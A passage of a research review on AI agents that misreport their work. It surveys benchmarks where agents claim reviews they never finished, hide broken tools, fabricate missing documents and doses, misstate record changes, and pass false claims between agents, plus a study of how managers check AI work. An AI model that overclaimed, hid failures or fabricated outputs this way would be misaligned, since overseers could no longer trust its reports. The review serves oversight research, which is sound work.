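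The 67.9% and 80.4% rates are for long, demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. Five tasks are too few to represent office work in general.

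The test is too lenient in another respect. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines, and OverclaimBench counts that as a complete review.

### Delegating the reading

Since the agents were skipping files, an obvious remedy is to split up the reading. Smyth and colleagues had six Claude and GPT models do the five tasks another 1,200 times. They told the agent to give substantial parts of the review to subagents in half of the runs, and to do everything itself in the other half.

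Delegation raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. It reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600.

However, the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading more often, 93.8% of the time with subagents compared with 80.7% without. The increase came from the Claude models, since the GPT models' rate was above 90% either way.

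Delegation still helps someone who receives these briefs. The published rates imply about 276 misleading briefs without subagents and 183 with them. Among briefs that admitted no gap, about 52% were misleading without subagents and 31% with them. But admissions fell from about 66 to 12, so a reader gets fewer warnings about the gaps that remain.

This has at least two plausible explanations. An agent that delegates may not know which files its subagents skipped. Delegation may also have fixed the reviews with large, obvious gaps, leaving those where a few skipped files went unnoticed. Smyth and colleagues pooled what the main agent and its subagents had read, so their figures don't show whether the main agent or a subagent introduced the false claim.

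### Broken tools and missing files

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents said so when their tasks had been made impossible, whereas the agents in OverclaimBench could have finished their work. The paper borrows the term "upward deception" from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. Its 200 tasks covered fields such as medicine, economics and law, and it tested 11 models in wide use in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

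| What went wrong | Cases in which the agent hid it, on average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could not open the file | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacked the information needed | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The file was unreadable, and the agent used a similarly named one | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the file | 72.1% | 30.0–97.5% |
| The file to download did not exist | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

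The agents had often noted the problem in their logs. One agent searched for the dose of a blood thinner, logged that it had found none, and then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

In the download tasks, some agents wrote the missing document themselves and saved it under the requested name. In 22.3% of cases where the download tool was missing, and 45.0% of cases where the document did not exist, they did this without any hint that the text was made up. In one example, the user asked for a government white paper on AI security that did not exist, and an analysis of it. The agent wrote both and reported that it had finished the two tasks.

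Fabricated files can pass even a state check. Anyone who checked the folder would have found the white paper there, and could have caught the fabrication only by comparing the text with an outside source or reading the agent's log.

Guo and colleagues then changed the instructions for three of the models. Many of the reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. Dropping that requirement cut the share of failures that stayed hidden from 87.5% to 47.5% for one model, from 95.0% to 72.5% for another and from 87.5% to 52.5% for the third. Companies often require fixed formats so that other software can read the answer, but a format with no space for "I could not open the file" makes a false report more likely. Telling the models not to guess and to report problems also helped, though 25% to 50% of failures stayed hidden.

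For the 2026 conference version, Guo and colleagues added a test of a dedicated tool for reporting failure. The tool reduced the rate of hidden failures from 92.5% to 25.0% when the agent could not open a file, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing.

Newer models have since replaced most of those in this study, so the exact rates are dated. Unlike the other models, GPT-5 never hid that a document did not exist, which the researchers attribute to OpenAI's efforts to train it against deception. However, it hid the missing download tool in 72.5% of cases.

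### Instructions that reward good news

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) kept each task the same and varied the circumstances. The test has 1,532 pairs, each with a neutral version of a task and a version that adds a threat, a reward, a lack of oversight or a conflicting demand. For instance, the altered version might warn the agent that missing a deadline could lead to its replacement, or mention that the system accepts whatever review status the agent enters.

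In the tasks most like ordinary work reports, agents used tools and reported the results. On these tasks, the nine models deceived in an average of 9.8% of neutral cases and 51.3% of altered ones. In long workflows, where agents had to correct their earlier statements as new facts arrived, the average was 31.3% in neutral cases and 87.0% in altered ones. Coding tasks had the lowest rate in the altered versions, 37.3%, perhaps because tests can expose false claims about code.

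In the tool tasks, rewards led to the highest rate of deception for eight of the nine models, while threats led to the lowest for seven. Combining inducements reduced deception in Claude Opus 5, the only model tested this way. With a reward alone it deceived in 58.7% of cases, but with all four inducements it deceived in 19.3% and refused in 57.0%. The manipulation may have become obvious. If so, an ordinary-looking target is more dangerous than heavy-handed pressure, though results from one model are weak evidence.

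Some of the altered tasks come close to requesting a false report. In one, a department requires the agent to preserve the original conclusion of a claim assessment without reopening the review. An agent that hides contrary evidence there is partly following instructions, so these rates aren't a good measure of how often agents lie unprompted. They are still relevant to organizations, because the manager who sets the target may also rely on the report.

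DecepEval also shows that a single rate is a poor measure of a model's honesty. GPT-5.6-Sol deceived in only 2.2% of the neutral tool tasks, but 56 of its 100 briefs in OverclaimBench were misleading. One likely reason is that a failed tool returns an error message, which the agent only has to pass on, whereas an agent in OverclaimBench gets no notice that it has skipped a file. The agents that Guo and colleagues tested often hid the error messages they received, but they used older models, and many had to answer in a fixed format.

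### Clean endings and wrong records

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

ThinkingBox is a test environment for failures of this kind. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used it to run 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business workflows in retail, travel, car insurance, bank IT support and consulting. A language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, at 66.5%, and succeeded in all 20 attempts on 241 of the 507 workflows.

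Most failed runs looked like successes. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 of the models. In 80.9% of them, the agent had used a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally. In 67.2%, the last tool response also contained no error. The same models succeeded in about 41,800 runs. Even if all of those met this stricter standard, at least 56% of the runs that met it were failures. A dashboard that counted such runs as successes would be wrong more often than right, although several of the 12 models were weak and a company would probably choose a better one.

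The failures in the published logs vary widely. In one, an employee with read-only access to an internal tool asked for permission to make changes. The agent tried to grant it but got an error because the employee already had some access. The agent then replied that it had updated the access. Comparing the reply with the log would have exposed this false report.

In another log, an AI insurance agent gave a customer a third payment extension when the limit was two. It accurately told her that she now had three on record, and marked the ticket as solved. The message matches the log, so only someone who knew the limit would see that the agent should have refused.

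These results do not give a rate of false reports. A run can end cleanly with an honest account of what went wrong. For 477 of the 507 tasks, the test does not check the agent's final message, so an agent that made the right change but described it wrongly would pass.

### Why agents report falsely

Some false reports may be plain misjudgements. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents that controlled robots had to judge from camera images and sensor readings whether they had finished. Across three set-ups, they wrongly claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that act in physical environments, found that some agents claimed success when they had made no progress. They might have misjudged the situation or reported success as the default way to end a task, but the test could not distinguish between these explanations.

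An agent can also misjudge what it reads. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a faulty proof, and in some runs the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, certified the proof, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. The model may have recognized a familiar proof and reconstructed it from memory instead of checking the text it was given. That would explain a missed error, but it hardly explains an agent's claim to have read 239 files that it never opened.

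Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could produce such claims. One is specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing what its developers wanted. During training, a grader scores the model's attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what scores well. If the grader sees only the final report, an agent that admits to skipping forty files may score lower than one that claims to have read them all, and training would then make such admissions less likely.

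The other is goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it later. This could lead an agent to make false reports even if no grader had ever rewarded one. Suppose the training tasks were so short that the agent always did the work it reported. An agent that had learned to say the work was done would have earned the same rewards as one that had learned to do it. The difference would appear only when the work became long enough to skip.

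The two explanations call for different remedies. Graders that check the log would address the first, while the second requires training tasks long or hard enough that what a model does sometimes differs from what it claims to have done. Researchers could test the first explanation by training two copies of a model, one with a grader that can see the log and one with a grader that can't, and comparing how often each copy overclaims. Smyth and colleagues tested neither explanation.

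Some indirect evidence supports the first. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to simulate tool responses, which learned to insert assurances of success. This raised its scores from a judge without making its predictions more accurate.

OpenAI then trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading. This result and the low rate for GPT-5.6-Sol on broken tools suggest that a model can learn to admit that a task was impossible without learning to admit that it skipped part of a possible one. That is still a guess, because nobody has compared otherwise identical models with and without the training.

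Grading by results does not solve the problem either. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two training runs in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips without permission and the tool rejected the attempt. One agent apologized for the error, while the other claimed to have delivered the clips. Both later got permission, completed the task and received full reward, because the grader checked only the final state. When a task fails, a grader that gives zero for any wrong database, as ThinkingBox does, gives an honest admission of failure the same score as a false claim of success.

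Guo and colleagues add a more immediate cause, which is that an agent may treat a tool failure as a minor glitch because it appears as one line of text among many, with no instruction on what to do about it. Hidden failures became less common when agents had the reporting tool, which fits this explanation because the tool gave them a clear way to respond.

Researchers have tested causes in the agent's instructions much more thoroughly than causes in its training. When they changed the answer format, the promised reward or the means of reporting failure, the rate of false reports also changed. A company can adjust all three without knowing how its model was trained.

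### What enters the decision chain

These experiments measure how often false reports enter a decision chain under particular conditions, and what kinds they are. They can't show what happens next, because nobody acts on the reports. Three terms in the cost model are still unknown: the chance that a reader catches a false report, the cost of correcting it, and the loss if everyone misses it. In OverclaimBench, the judge that reads a misleading brief already has the list of untouched files, which no manager would have.

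Li and colleagues made the simulated customers in ThinkingBox cooperative. One of them asked about a ticket for a missing parcel. Company policy required the agent to put the ticket on hold during an investigation, but the agent only read out the ticket's current status. The customer replied, "Thanks, that solves it." A real person still waiting for a parcel might have asked again.

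## Experiments on reports passed from agent to agent

An agent's report often reaches another agent before it reaches a person, and in many systems each agent works from the previous one's summary. OverclaimBench could not show whether a main agent or its subagents introduced a false claim, but other researchers have studied how reports pass between agents. They usually give one agent a false statement and record whether the agents that receive it adopt, question or correct it.

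In these experiments, false statements spread to anywhere from almost none to all of the agents in a team. Much of the difference comes from how the statement reaches an agent and whether that agent has anything to compare it with.

### Bare claims and endorsed claims

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count an agent as having adopted a false statement if the agent's output states it or draws a conclusion that would fail without it. Mentioning the statement only to reject it doesn't count. A team reaches false consensus when the share of agents that have adopted the statement rises above a set threshold and stays there for several rounds.

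Researchers built teams of three or four agents in six common software frameworks, with roles such as architect, engineer and reviewer. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source's move in the instructions of one agent, usually the first to act. Every agent eventually adopted the notice in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89.2% did in the sixth, LangChain. The reviewer agents did not reliably stop it from spreading.

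These figures are probably close to a worst case, because a model treats its own instructions as more authoritative than a message from another agent. In a second experiment, the false claim arrived as an ordinary message. When stated plainly, it corrupted 46.7% of final results in one combination of framework and task, and at most 11.7% in every other. The researchers then presented the claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator in one version, and as an urgent security fix in another. These versions corrupted 76.7% to 100% of final results in five of the frameworks, and 31.7% to 51.7% in the sixth, CrewAI.

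The agents mostly resisted a false claim presented on its own but accepted one that came with an endorsement or a warning. Xie and colleagues added these deliberately, as an attacker would, but a claim can also gain an endorsement in an ordinary handover, as when a team lead repeats an agent's ticket in a weekly update.

The rank of the person making a claim can have a similar effect. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated several office workflows, including one in which reviewer agents had to find the cause of an incident while someone wrongly blamed a vendor. When the claim came from an intern, the reviewers blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs. When it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer, they did so in 20.0% and opened fewer of the evidence records. In a follow-up, the power seemed to matter more than the title, but there were only 12 runs per condition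 and the difference could be due to chance.

### How the shape of the team matters

Two of the frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested use a central agent, which reads every worker's report and writes every worker's next instruction. When the researchers planted the error in the central agent, all the agents adopted it. When they planted it in a worker, the adoption rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A central agent can protect the team by rejecting a worker's false claim instead of passing it on.

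Xie and colleagues also model the spread mathematically. Suppose an agent reads messages from n others, each of which has adopted the false statement with probability s. If β is the chance that one such agent passes it on in a given round, then:

```
chance of adopting = 1 - (1 - β s(1)) (1 - β s(2)) ... (1 - β s(n))
```

For a team of five agents that all read one another, the researchers estimated β at 0.37. This means that an agent that hears the statement from one other agent has a 37% chance of adopting it in that round, and an agent that hears it from all four others has an 84% chance. The formula treats each repetition as a separate chance to persuade, even if all four agents got the statement from the same sentence. The estimate comes from a test with a meaningless codeword that the agents had no reason to doubt, so it measures how readily they repeat a statement more than how readily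 they believe it.

The full model adds a rate δ at which agents drop the statement. Under this model, a small error starts to grow only if β times ρ exceeds δ, where ρ measures how strongly messages feed back through the network. The value of ρ is 4 for five agents that all read one another and 0 for a one-way chain. The rule therefore predicts no growth in a chain, but the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the researchers' five-agent chain. Xie and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, and it is a poor guide to a decision chain that runs from a ticket to an update to a dashboard, because a claim can travel down a chain without feedback as long as each reader passes it on.

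Network shape also affects which details survive. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tests networks of two to six agents on 900 tasks in software and data engineering. The first agent receives an identifier, such as the name of a data source, that later agents should pass on exactly. The score is the share of the network's layers that the identifier gets through. Across the four fairly small models tested, the average score ranged from 62.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 94.0% for Qwen-3.5-35B.

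For GPT-4.1 mini, the score was between 96% and 100% in networks where most agents could read one another directly, and 50% where separate branches merged. Across the four models, handovers in merging networks lost the identifier 1.6 to 5 times as often as those in a straight chain. In the paper's opening example, one agent passes on the name of a verified software image, another names a different image, and a third writes a valid deployment file that leaves out the verified one, with no sign that anything is missing. The researchers designed each task for a particular network, so the tasks may account for some of the difference between networks.

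An agent that merges status reports can just as easily drop a qualification such as "except those with format errors", because usually only one of the reports includes it.

Mazumder and colleagues' benchmark measures false beliefs separately, by putting a false fact into one agent's context and counting the share of later responses that treat it as true. This share, which includes responses that rely on the fact without repeating it, ranged from 17.7% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40.3% for Llama. In one task, an agent planning firewall rules asked whether traffic on port 8080, the planted false port number, went in both directions. One human annotator interpreted the question as doubt, but the researchers counted it as adoption because the agent was planning its rules around that port.

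They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical case in which the claim that "the vulnerability was patched" spreads through a team and leaves unpatched systems in use. The firewall example suggests how this could happen. An agent that asks when the patch went live sounds careful, but it has already accepted that there was a patch.

The spread of false beliefs clearly depended on network shape in only one of the four models, unlike the loss of identifiers. Merging reports may therefore lose useful details without removing falsehoods.

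### Status labels that change at a handover

Most planted errors concern facts about the world or the task, whereas a false report concerns work someone did or a decision someone made. A simulated sales workflow by Ma and colleagues comes closer to the second case. Agents pass a customer's request for a discount through a deal summary, the customer database, a sales forecast and an email to the customer. Nobody plants a false statement, so any error about the request's status arises as the agents pass it on.

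In one run, a finance manager said in a meeting that they personally leaned towards an 18% discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. The summary left out that caveat, the database recorded the request as reviewed, and the email to the customer said the discount was approved.

Across 150 runs with ten models, 38 customer emails (25.3%) misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. Only 2.1% of the first summaries got the decision wrong, compared with 28.7% of the database entries that followed. The error most often began in the database's status field. But the summaries contributed to the errors, since 93.8% of them misstated how firm the underlying statements were. Without the original doubt, an agent had less reason to hesitate when filling in the status field.

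On the second pass through the workflow, 39.6% of deal summaries misstated the decision, up from 2.1%. By then the agents were probably using records that contained the first pass's errors.

Incorrect information appeared at a handover in 96 cases, and a later step stopped it before it reached the customer in 60 of them. The later stages therefore had a combined catch probability of about 63%. This is one of the few measurements of that term in the cost model, but it is hard to say how far it would apply to a real sales department.

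Ma and colleagues then had one agent diagnose the failures and another rewrite the workflow to prevent them. In 20 new runs of the repaired sales workflow, three emails still misstated the status. Once repaired, the four other workflows they studied each ran 20 times without the targeted failure. This comparison is small and uses one model, but it suggests that misstated status may be harder to prevent by redesigning the workflow than failures such as spending above a shared limit.

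The researchers' auditing agent found the same pattern in other people's systems. In 100 logs from seven agent frameworks, it repeatedly found a later agent treating an earlier one's error or uncertainty as an established fact or a completed step.

### Contradicting evidence that nobody used

By planting an error, researchers can study how a falsehood spreads under conditions they choose. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, instead examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions and programming tasks. For each run, they looked for the earliest error that led to the failure and traced it to the point where the failure became visible.

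The errors usually began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 25 runs the first error was a fabrication, such as a false claim to have looked something up or verified it. The path from the first error to the symptom had a median of five recorded hops, with a range of two to eight. A hop is a point at which an agent reused the error. The same agent could do so several times, so five hops do not necessarily mean five handovers.

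In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure appeared. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. In 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on, and in 41, an agent had received it but never mentioned it. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in some way in 34, usually by changing the plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the error. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the false assumption behind it, so the problem returned in another form.

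These numbers understate how often agents correct errors, because the sample leaves out runs that succeeded after an agent caught an error. The sales workflow, where later steps stopped 60 of 96 errors, is a better guide to how often correction happens, while the failed runs show what went wrong when it didn't. Also, an AI model, Claude, did all the annotation. For 88 of the runs, Wang and colleagues could compare the step Claude chose as the error's origin with a step that human annotators had marked as decisive. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of them.

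Agents can also fail to ask for evidence. In another of Ma and colleagues' workflows, a specialist agent had a channel for checking what information a requester was allowed to see. It never used the channel in 90 runs, and unauthorized requesters received restricted information in 70 of them. The missed check concerned permission rather than truth, but a reader who never opens the log also skips an available check.

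A false answer may come from the program that runs the agents rather than from an agent. Wang and colleagues found that in 25 of 58 runs in one public collection, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those runs, the collection's labels attributed the failure to some other agent. Anyone tracing the source of a false report should therefore check whether an agent wrote it.

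Xie and colleagues argue that an error takes more work to correct as later work builds on it. As evidence, they count the rounds of output that contained the error before an intervention. The average was 1.0 when the intervention came at step two, 2.9 at step four and 3.9 at step six. Intervening later almost inevitably raises this count, because it leaves more time for the error to appear. The count measures how much material might need correcting, but not how much work the correction took or whether it succeeded.

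### A relay with something to gain

In the experiments described so far, the agents passing on information had no reason to distort it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave one agent a reason to do so. Two agents controlled drones exploring a grid whose cells were worth between −1 and 2 points. In each round, a coordinator chose four cells and told only the first agent, which could see the whole map, which ones it had chosen. The first agent told the second what the cells were worth, the second picked one, and the first then picked from the rest. Both had instructions to maximize the team's score first and their own score second.

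In eight experiments of four rounds each, the first agent reported 128 values to a second agent, which had no way to check them. Of these values, 72 were false, and the share of false values in each experiment ranged from 37.5% to 75%. Most of the changes were small, such as reporting a 2 as a 1 or the reverse.

In one round, the first agent reported a cell worth 2 as worth 0, and a cell worth 1 as worth 2. The second agent chose the cell with the inflated value, which left the cell worth 2 for the first agent. Together they scored 3 points, the most that any two of the four cells could give. A manager watching only the team's total would have seen nothing wrong, because the false reports changed only how the points were divided.

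Huang and colleagues interpret this as a calculated trade-off between personal gain and the team's result. They may be right, but they describe no version of the experiment in which the first agent had no score of its own, so it is unclear how many values it would have misreported without one. The experiment does show that a recipient who depends on a single relay can receive mostly false information while the overall result looks fine. A company could create a similar situation by scoring a coordinating agent on closed tickets and letting it summarize its subagents' work.

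### When more agents correct an error and when they entrench it

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) reports results that look more encouraging. The researchers had three copies of a model debate questions on general knowledge, common sense and morality. One, two or all three copies first read a false passage that supported a wrong answer, with no warning that it might be unreliable. The researchers compared each debate with a vote among three copies that had read the same material but did not debate.

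Agents that disagreed with a lone misinformed agent switched to its answer no more often than they switched to the answer of a dissenting agent that had not read the false passage. On the common-sense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage did 25% to 28% of the damage of misleading all three.

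But discussion contributed little to this resilience, which came mostly from the two sound agents outnumbering the misinformed one. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than a vote without discussion, and on the moral questions, debate followed by a vote was 7 to 12 percentage points worse. In debates with five agents, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started out wrong had the right answer by their last turn.

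Discussion did help once most of the agents had read the false passage, beating the silent vote by up to 24 points, or 29 if the last speaker's answer decided the outcome, though the third model gained on only some of the questions. Even so, a fully misinformed team did 16 to 45 points worse than a single agent that had never seen the passage.

The contrast with Xie and colleagues' teams, where a planted notice reached nearly everyone, is smaller than it looks. In a debate about a general-knowledge question, agents that haven't read the false passage can outvote the error because they may know the answer from training. Agents reading a status report usually have no such independent knowledge, since they can't have learned in training whether last night's migration copied every record.

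Becker and colleagues cite a digital forensics test in which models read an examiner's conclusion about file timestamps. The conclusion rested on an unsupported premise about Windows 10. Most of the models confirmed the conclusion even though they knew enough to object.

Speaking order also affected how often other agents adopted a misinformed agent's answer. When the misinformed agent spoke last, they did so in 24% to 62% of cases where they had disagreed, compared with 0% to 17% when it spoke first. If the last speaker's answer counted as the team's decision, a misinformed agent in that position could also decide the outcome alone. A chain of summaries gives similar power to the agent that writes the final one.

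False corroboration, in which checks agree misleadingly because they rely on the same source, is one of the 13 risks Ma and colleagues list, but not one of the five they tested. The debates offer the closest evidence, because every misinformed agent in a debate read the same false passage. In the five-agent debates, accuracy fell from 75–87% with no misinformed agents to 37–58% when all five were misinformed. Guessing would score 50%, so an answer that all five agreed on was then about as reliable as a guess. Becker and colleagues did not give the agents different false passages, so the results don't show how much of the harm came from sharing a source.

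An additional agent is therefore most useful if it can look at the database, file or original log instead of the summary the others have read.

### Blocking false claims between agents

Xie and colleagues also built a program that sits between agents and inspects each message before delivery. It splits the message into individual claims and compares each one with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the program holds the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. It treats all other claims as uncertain.

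The program has three settings for uncertain claims. "Speed" forwards them with a warning label, "balanced" looks up only those from influential agents such as coordinators, and "strict" looks up all of them. The researchers compared these settings with three other protections and averaged the results over three frameworks and three ways of presenting the false claim.

| Protection | Results free of the false claim | Results that were also usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
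|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Safety filter on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Rules on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

(Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and determine much of the price of running it.)

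Self-review looks better in this average than it should, because it worked mainly against plainly stated claims, which rarely spread anyway. When the claim came with an endorsement or a security warning, self-review kept between 0.8% and 19.2% of results clean. The safety filter and the routing rules kept more results clean, mostly by stopping the work.

Switching from the speed setting to the strict setting nearly tripled token use and increased protection by another five percentage points. Protection was also below average in some cases. In one framework, the speed setting kept only 58.3% of results clean when the false claim looked like company policy.

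The program had to block suspect claims to protect the results. When the researchers let it identify these claims but not stop them, only 3.1% of results stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no protection. Wang and colleagues' failed runs suggest the same thing, since agents in those runs flagged problems and carried on.

Becker and colleagues also found that a verifier agent, which listed unsupported claims just before the vote, never improved accuracy. It changed 2% to 25% of final answers and lowered accuracy on the moral questions for two of the three models. It spoke after the others had stated their answers, and it could not block anything. A simpler measure, one sentence in the prompt warning that the extra information might be unreliable, worked better. It recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when all three agents were misinformed and voted, and up to 28 when the last speaker decided.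 When the information was true, the warning did not significantly lower accuracy in votes.

Xie and colleagues' program looks up uncertain claims in a knowledge base that the researchers built. No knowledge base would contain a claim such as "all records copied and checked", so the program could settle it only if the company also connected the program to the two databases and let it perform a state check. Otherwise the claim would go forward labeled as unconfirmed. The label would still help, as long as it was kept at the next handover.

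### How a simulated team differs from a company

These experiments are weak evidence of how much harm a false report does, because they put almost nothing at risk. In 92 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, no action touched a shared or outside system. When an agent wrongly promises a simulated customer an 18% discount, no business loses money and no real customer is disappointed.

People in a simulation also carry no liability. A salesperson who might have to answer for the discount has a reason to call the pricing committee before sending the email, and a reason to keep quiet after sending it. The first reaction would raise the probability of catching a false report and the second would lower it, but prompts that describe an agent's role are unlikely to reproduce either well.

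Researchers can simulate a deadline more easily. In 149 of 240 runs of a contract-review workflow by Ma and colleagues, agents bypassed the reviewer who had the necessary policy evidence. Of the changes the researchers tried, removing time pressure did the most to improve both the choice of reviewer and the detection of the key problem in the contract. A sentence about urgency therefore affects agents, but this result doesn't establish whether it affects them the way a queue of thirty tickets affects a team lead.

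The simulated teams are also more uniform than real ones. In each of Becker and colleagues' debates, all the agents were copies of the same model, so they had the same gaps in their knowledge. People in a company have different training and contacts, which should make their mistakes less alike, unless they all rely on the same dashboard.

A company's chain may also include other organizations' agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent from those in which agents from several organizations interact. In the first kind, a company could put a program like Xie and colleagues' on every message path. But when a supplier's agent reports that it has shipped an order, the company can inspect the message but may have no access to the log behind it.

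People in a company also know things that never pass through the chain. An account manager copied on the discount email might remember that the pricing committee doesn't meet until Thursday, and an engineer might hear over lunch that the migration had trouble with date formats. The simulated agents had only the messages and records the researchers gave them.

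## Experiments and surveys on managers who read reports

A manager who doubts an agent's report can open the log, ask a colleague or delay the next step. Simulated teams can't show how often managers do this, but a randomized experiment with HR and finance managers gives some evidence. Older research on software projects, from before agents wrote reports, shows how people slanted theirs.

### Identical documents under three labels

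In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers check work less carefully when it comes from an AI "employee". They first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in HR and finance. Of these, 31% said their organization's leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organization listed AI agents on an organization or workflow chart.

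About a week later, the researchers invited the same people to review five documents in 20 minutes. HR managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budget documents, all with built-in errors. The analysis covers the 813 of 857 participants who passed an attention check.

Managers in the same field all saw the same documents, but the introduction attributed the documents to one of three authors, chosen at random. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who had reported to them for six months and appeared on the department's organization chart. The rest read the same about Alex, a human employee.

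Afterwards, managers could ask for another reviewer. They also divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organization's leaders.

The detailed results come from a March 2026 draft that the researchers marked as preliminary. They released a newer version on 1 July, and *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) reports the same main result from that version.

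### What the label changed

Managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work caught 41% of the errors on average. This is one of the few measurements of how likely a human reader is to catch an error. The rate is low for experienced people who had been told to look for errors in a familiar kind of document, though some may have run out of time.

In the full sample, the label had no significant effect on any main outcome, but it seemed to affect managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on a chart.

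| | Full sample, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Organizations with AI agents on a chart, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 41% | 0 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Flagged passages that were really errors | 70% | −3 points | 70% | −8 points |
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for another reviewer, with a reward at stake | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
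| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

The F1 score combines the first two rows into one number between 0 and 1. It falls when a manager misses errors or flags correct text. The score dropped by 0.07 from 0.44, or about 16%, which is the paper's headline figure. Requests for another reviewer rose from 50% to 72%, a relative increase of about 44%.

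Calling the author a human employee did not have these effects. In organizations that list AI agents on their org chart, managers who thought they were checking the work of Alex, a human employee, caught about 5 percentage points more of the errors than managers checking the AI tool's work. They were also about 14 percentage points less likely to ask for another reviewer. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that delegation in general does not explain the drop in errors caught.

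Wiles and colleagues think the explanation is accountability. In their view, people check a tool's output because they regard it as their own work, but they regard an employee's mistakes as the employee's. Wiles told Dunham that someone who started calling a spreadsheet Steve might eventually believe that Steve had made the mistake. One manager the researchers interviewed said of an AI's error that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

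The introductions differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had only recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and it is reasonable to check a new tool more carefully than an established colleague. But familiarity alone is unlikely to explain the result, because Alex had also been there for six months and managers checked Alex's work at least as well as the tool's.

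A bigger concern is that the result depends on few people. If 23% of the 813 participants worked in organizations that list AI agents on an organizational chart, only about 62 of them saw each label. The label's effect on F1 was 0.084 worse in these organizations than elsewhere. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.16, so the difference could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. The evidence on requests for another reviewer is stronger, with a difference of 25 points and an interval from about 8 to 42.

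The researchers may also not have planned the split by organization chart as their main comparison. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the experiment's public registration, lists the three labels and the outcomes but doesn't mention organization charts. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026), a blog post about a later version of the paper, notes that this was not the primary registered split. Researchers who compare enough subgroups will sometimes find an effect by chance. Wiles and colleagues also split the sample by daily AI use, industry and company size, and none of these splits produced the same pattern. They take this as evidence that the charts themselves matter. That may be right, but organizations that list AI agents on their charts could differ from others in ways the survey did not measure.

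What managers said about their checking did not predict very well how many errors they caught. In organizations that list AI agents on their organization chart, 66% of managers said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% in other organizations. But when a report was labeled as the work of an AI tool, managers in the first group caught 37% of the errors, compared with 42% for the other managers.

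### How 16% became 18%

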